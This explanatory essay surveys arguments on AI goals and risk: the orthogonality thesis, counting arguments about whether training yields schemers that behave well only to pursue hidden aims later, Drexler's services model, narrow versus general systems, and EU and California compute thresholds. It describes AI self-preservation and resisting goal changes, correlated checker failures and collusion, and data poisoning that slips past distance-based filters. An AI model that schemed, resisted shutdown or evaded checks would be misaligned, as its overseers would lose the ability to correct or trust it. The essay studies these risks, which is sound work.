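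One objection is that some goals are irrational, so a truly intelligent agent would give them up. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but a superb planner might lack the ability to grasp them. Defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at planning, makes the thesis easier to defend. It is also the right definition for questions of safety, because the damage an agent can do depends on how well it plans.

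The vastness of the design space gives the thesis only weak support, since most designs don't work. A better argument is based on how agents with different goals could be built. Suppose a program predicts the results of each action, scores them and takes the action with the best score. If someone replaces only the scoring rule, the program will pursue a different goal just as skilfully. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He argues for this using both theoretical agents such as AIXI and physically possible agents.

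None of this makes strange goals probable. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give an AI any particular goal. He does claim elsewhere in the paper that an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This claim about reachability was plausible when people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand. But a language model learns from human writing, so training one to act like a helpful person may well be easier than training one to care only about counting sand.

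Bostrom also gives three ways to predict an AI's goals. If its designers are competent, it will have the goals they intended. If they copied it from a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. Whatever its final goal, it will probably have reasons to stay in operation and keep that goal unchanged. For example, an AI with the goal of counting grains of sand would stop counting if someone switched it off or gave it another goal.

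### Counting goals

To get from possible goals to probable ones, people often use a counting argument. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, set out a well-known example in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training.
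2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help with nearly all of them.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers that get high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the ways to assign a sum to every pair, nearly all those that fit the 992 examples give the wrong sum for almost all the other pairs. One chosen at random would get about one in 19,999 of the remaining sums right. But networks trained on this problem do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

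Bad networks are not hard to find either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that made almost no mistakes on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Many were close to an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5 per cent of the new data right. Belrose and Pope conclude that the mistake is to rely on the principle of indifference, which treats every outcome as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one.

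Defenders of the counting argument replied that they had always meant to count programs or parameter settings, not functions. Far more of these correspond to simple functions than to complex ones, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise. One commenter on the essay added that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same, because a short specification leaves more bits free. For example, "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and a system that fills the gap with the random bits that come next will probably get a strange goal.

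Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once they have unequal weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The same commenter described a video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games was enough for the agent to learn to go for it, even though countless odd rules would also have fitted the new games.

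This example is encouraging about simple agents, but it doesn't settle the question for schemers, because the agent didn't know it was in training. An AI that did know could collect the coin whatever its goal was, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal or correct the goal. The dispute is then about how likely training is to produce such an AI.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces a planner with a separate "slot" for its goal. Such a planner would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it ever got a different one, and it couldn't take shortcuts that suit only the present goal. This argument applies the case for specialisation to the inside of a single system. They think talk of an AI's goals is a summary of how it behaves, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. Such a low figure needs more support than the failure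 of one argument. They only sketch their other reasons, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of his argument, which he defends with a comparison. If we know only that Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. That seems right, but only as a starting estimate. If we learn that Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Facts about an AI's training can change the estimate in the same way, and researchers can investigate them.

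*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, explains the problem with Bertrand's paradox, a geometry puzzle. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. How likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How to choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
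| Pick a random point on a random radius, and draw the line at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line | 1/4 |

All three methods are "random", so the question has no answer until somebody chooses a method. The post's author argues that a "random goal" is just as undefined. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method that didn't deliberately favour them. The author answered with a biological example. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has given legs to most animals that intelligent.

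The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10^9999, but thought that training on human data might raise this to about 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50 per cent. The commenter said these numbers were only for illustration. If they were right, training, rather than the count of possible designs, would account for nearly all of the final estimate.

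The count also depends on how the system represents goals. If a friendly goal takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, a random string of that length has a 2^-1,000 chance of matching it. But suppose the system already has a million concepts, including helpfulness, and its goal is a pointer to one of them. The pointer takes about 20 bits, so a random choice would be right one time in a million, and modest training could overcome those odds. Nobody knows whether goals in real models resemble pointers. Until someone finds out, the variety of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent AI will be kind, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an unkind one is.

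### Safety in many services

Drexler's 2019 services model was partly an argument about safety. He pointed out that a group of services isn't the same as one agent with one goal, even if each service pursues its own goal rationally. He also found reassurance in the orthogonality thesis, which is usually cited as a reason for fear. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a limited one, such as translating a document by noon. A translator with that goal has little reason to gather money or resist being switched off.

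He argued that a service can have broad knowledge and still focus safely on one task. A translator, for example, may need to know a lot about law, cooking and football. People could also have services compete and check each other's work. He thought collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

It is unclear how well these checks would work if all the services came from one general model. Suppose five checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one dangerous plan in 100,000, but if they are copies that make identical mistakes, they miss one in ten. Real services would probably fall in between. In NVIDIA's olympiad entry, for example, the system's own checkers and a separate group of AI judges overrated the same two proofs.

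A collection of services can also behave like a single general agent. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) points out that any general ability is in principle a combination of many specialised operations, since all computers work that way. Suppose a port has separate services for making plans, writing software, buying equipment and reporting the results. If a short program keeps passing the results back to the planner with the instruction to move more cargo, the system as a whole pursues a long-term goal, although no single service does. Someone who inspected each service separately could easily miss this.

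Drexler listed this kind of emergent behaviour among the risks that need more study. He also accepted that the services could help malicious people or help somebody build a dangerous agent, and that his model would reduce but not solve the problem of controlling such agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a later forum post, argues that anyone who can build well-behaved general agents can easily build badly behaved ones with the same methods, whether or not they use safe tools as parts.

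If narrow systems dominated, the world would probably be safer from an accident in which one general agent takes control, because fewer such agents would exist and more services would be available to resist one. This would offer only weak protection against someone who built such an agent on purpose. Many narrow products also now contain a general model, so a market full of specialised products may provide little of this protection.

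### Building only narrow systems

People could also choose narrow systems for safety, even if the market did not favour them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks, however complicated it is inside. They admit that tasks are hard to count. For example, when a language model translates posts on a social network, its task might be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word".

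El-Mhamdi and colleagues go through the usual arguments against specialisation and find that most don't apply to machines. For example, repeating one small job all day makes people bored and ill, but there is no reason to think it harms an algorithm. They take Stein's paradox, a statistical result, more seriously. In its standard form, someone estimating three or more unrelated averages from noisy data can reduce the expected total squared error by combining the data instead of treating each average separately. This favours general systems, though the guarantee covers only the total, so any one estimate may get worse. They reply that combining data can take much more computing power and is unsafe if some of the data is private or malicious.

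Security is their main argument for specialisation. To cover many uses, developers train large models on text from all over the internet, which makes it hard to spot data that an attacker planted there. Adding parameters makes harmful data even harder to detect. Suppose honest contributions to training typically differ from the average by one unit in each parameter. A typical contribution is then about 10 units from the average in a model with 100 parameters, and about 31,600 units away in a model with a billion. An attacker can therefore shift a contribution to the larger model by thousands of units in one harmful direction without a distance-based filter flagging it. Models that accept longer inputs also give users more room to write prompts that bypass their restrictions.

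These are good arguments against very large models trained on unchecked data, but such models aren't always general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves note that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters.

Their engineering argument applies more directly to generality. If a part does one well-defined job, people can test it thoroughly and give it access only to what that job requires. Specialists have been able to study SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, for decades because it does only one thing. A model that sorts photographs doesn't need access to the internet or a keyboard, so a flaw in it can do only limited harm. However, nobody can write down exactly what counts as a correct translation or correct moderation of hate speech, and those are the tasks people most want learning systems to do.

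Keep the Future Human, an essay and website by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes a more targeted proposal. Aguirre would allow systems with high intelligence, high generality or high autonomy (the ability to act independently), but would forbid any that combine all three until their developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. AlphaFold would be acceptable because it does only one thing. So would a self-driving car, which acts by itself but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a contract. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre said that so far only humans combine the three properties, and that most current AI systems "sit there until you ask them to do something".

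He calls the permitted systems "tool AI", and claims that they could provide almost everything people want from AGI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a co-author of the experiments on making narrow networks, has made a similar argument. The claim is plausible for predicting protein structures or finding tumours, but much less so for work that involves many steps and skills, such as running a laboratory, unless people are willing to keep doing much of that work themselves.

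### The pull towards agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous online essayist Gwern, argues that people won't settle for tools, which only give answers, and will want agents, which act on those answers. For example, he says we want to be at our destination, not just to have good advice about the route.

Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 1.09 minutes, and the person accounts for 92 per cent of it. Speeding up the program further would save very little time, but removing the person would make the process about 12 times faster. A trading firm that kept the person would lose to one that didn't. The person may also stop improving the decisions. When humans and chess programs competed as teams, the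 humans at first improved the programs' play, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, run their own experiments and use more computation on hard problems. An agent can also imitate a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. That holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which may take a lot of data. Another objection is that most of a modern model's ability comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, and a fairly simple program around the model can supply the agency. This weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence, but it also means that a tool is very easy to turn into an agent.

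*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal, the answer may be to let the tool act, because it may be the most capable resource they have. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are already trying to make their systems act more independently, because users want this and it makes business sense. Gwern concedes that laws and fear of disasters can slow the process, but he thinks the pressure will remain. That pressure makes a voluntary limit on autonomy hard to keep, but it doesn't mean an enforced one must fail.

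Gwern's argument is about autonomy, and an agent can be narrow. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software that could do nothing but trade. Pure tools can be dangerous too. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a program for designing medicines to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues note, a system that only recommends posts can spread hatred if enough people act on what they read. A ban on generality would leave these systems legal, so narrow systems also need rules suited to their fields.

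### Where the law draws the line

Limiting generality requires a way to measure it, a threshold, and a way to keep systems below that threshold. Drexler's model instead requires a way to tell when a group of services has begun to act as one agent. Aguirre's proposal requires tests for intelligence and autonomy as well as generality, although a system that clearly lacks any one of the three would pass.

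Lawmakers have already had to define general AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer puts it on the market. Under the Act's preamble, a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by methods such as predicting the next word. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model is instead likely to count if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took more. If a general-purpose model's training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm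 and gives its developer extra duties.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion pieces of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each piece, so GPT-3 required about 3 × 10^23 calculations, just above the guidelines' threshold and far below the higher one. California's 2025 law on advanced AI similarly covers models that developers train on broad data and design for general use, but its main duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

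Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor measure of generality. A program could use 10^26 calculations and still play only chess. Better training methods can also produce the same breadth with less computing power, so models below a fixed threshold will become more capable over time. These flaws are tolerable in laws that mainly require documentation, testing and reports. They would matter much more in a ban, where a mistake could stop a useful narrow system or allow a dangerous general one.

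El-Mhamdi and colleagues have a different complaint about the European law. They say lobbying left some specialised systems with stricter rules than general ones, as if a family doctor had more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye. The Act sets its strictest rules by use, so a narrow program that screens job applicants can face heavier duties than a chatbot. Regulating by use is reasonable if the main danger is a bad decision about a person's job, but it doesn't address the dangers that come from a system's breadth.

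Testing what a model can do would be more direct than counting calculations. But a test of present skills can miss skills that a system could quickly learn, and researchers have recovered skills they had tried to prune from a network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would count a general model as specialised while an instruction limits users to one service, but a safety rule would have to count it as general. The rule would also have to cover combinations of systems, because a company could otherwise connect twenty that each stay just below the threshold.
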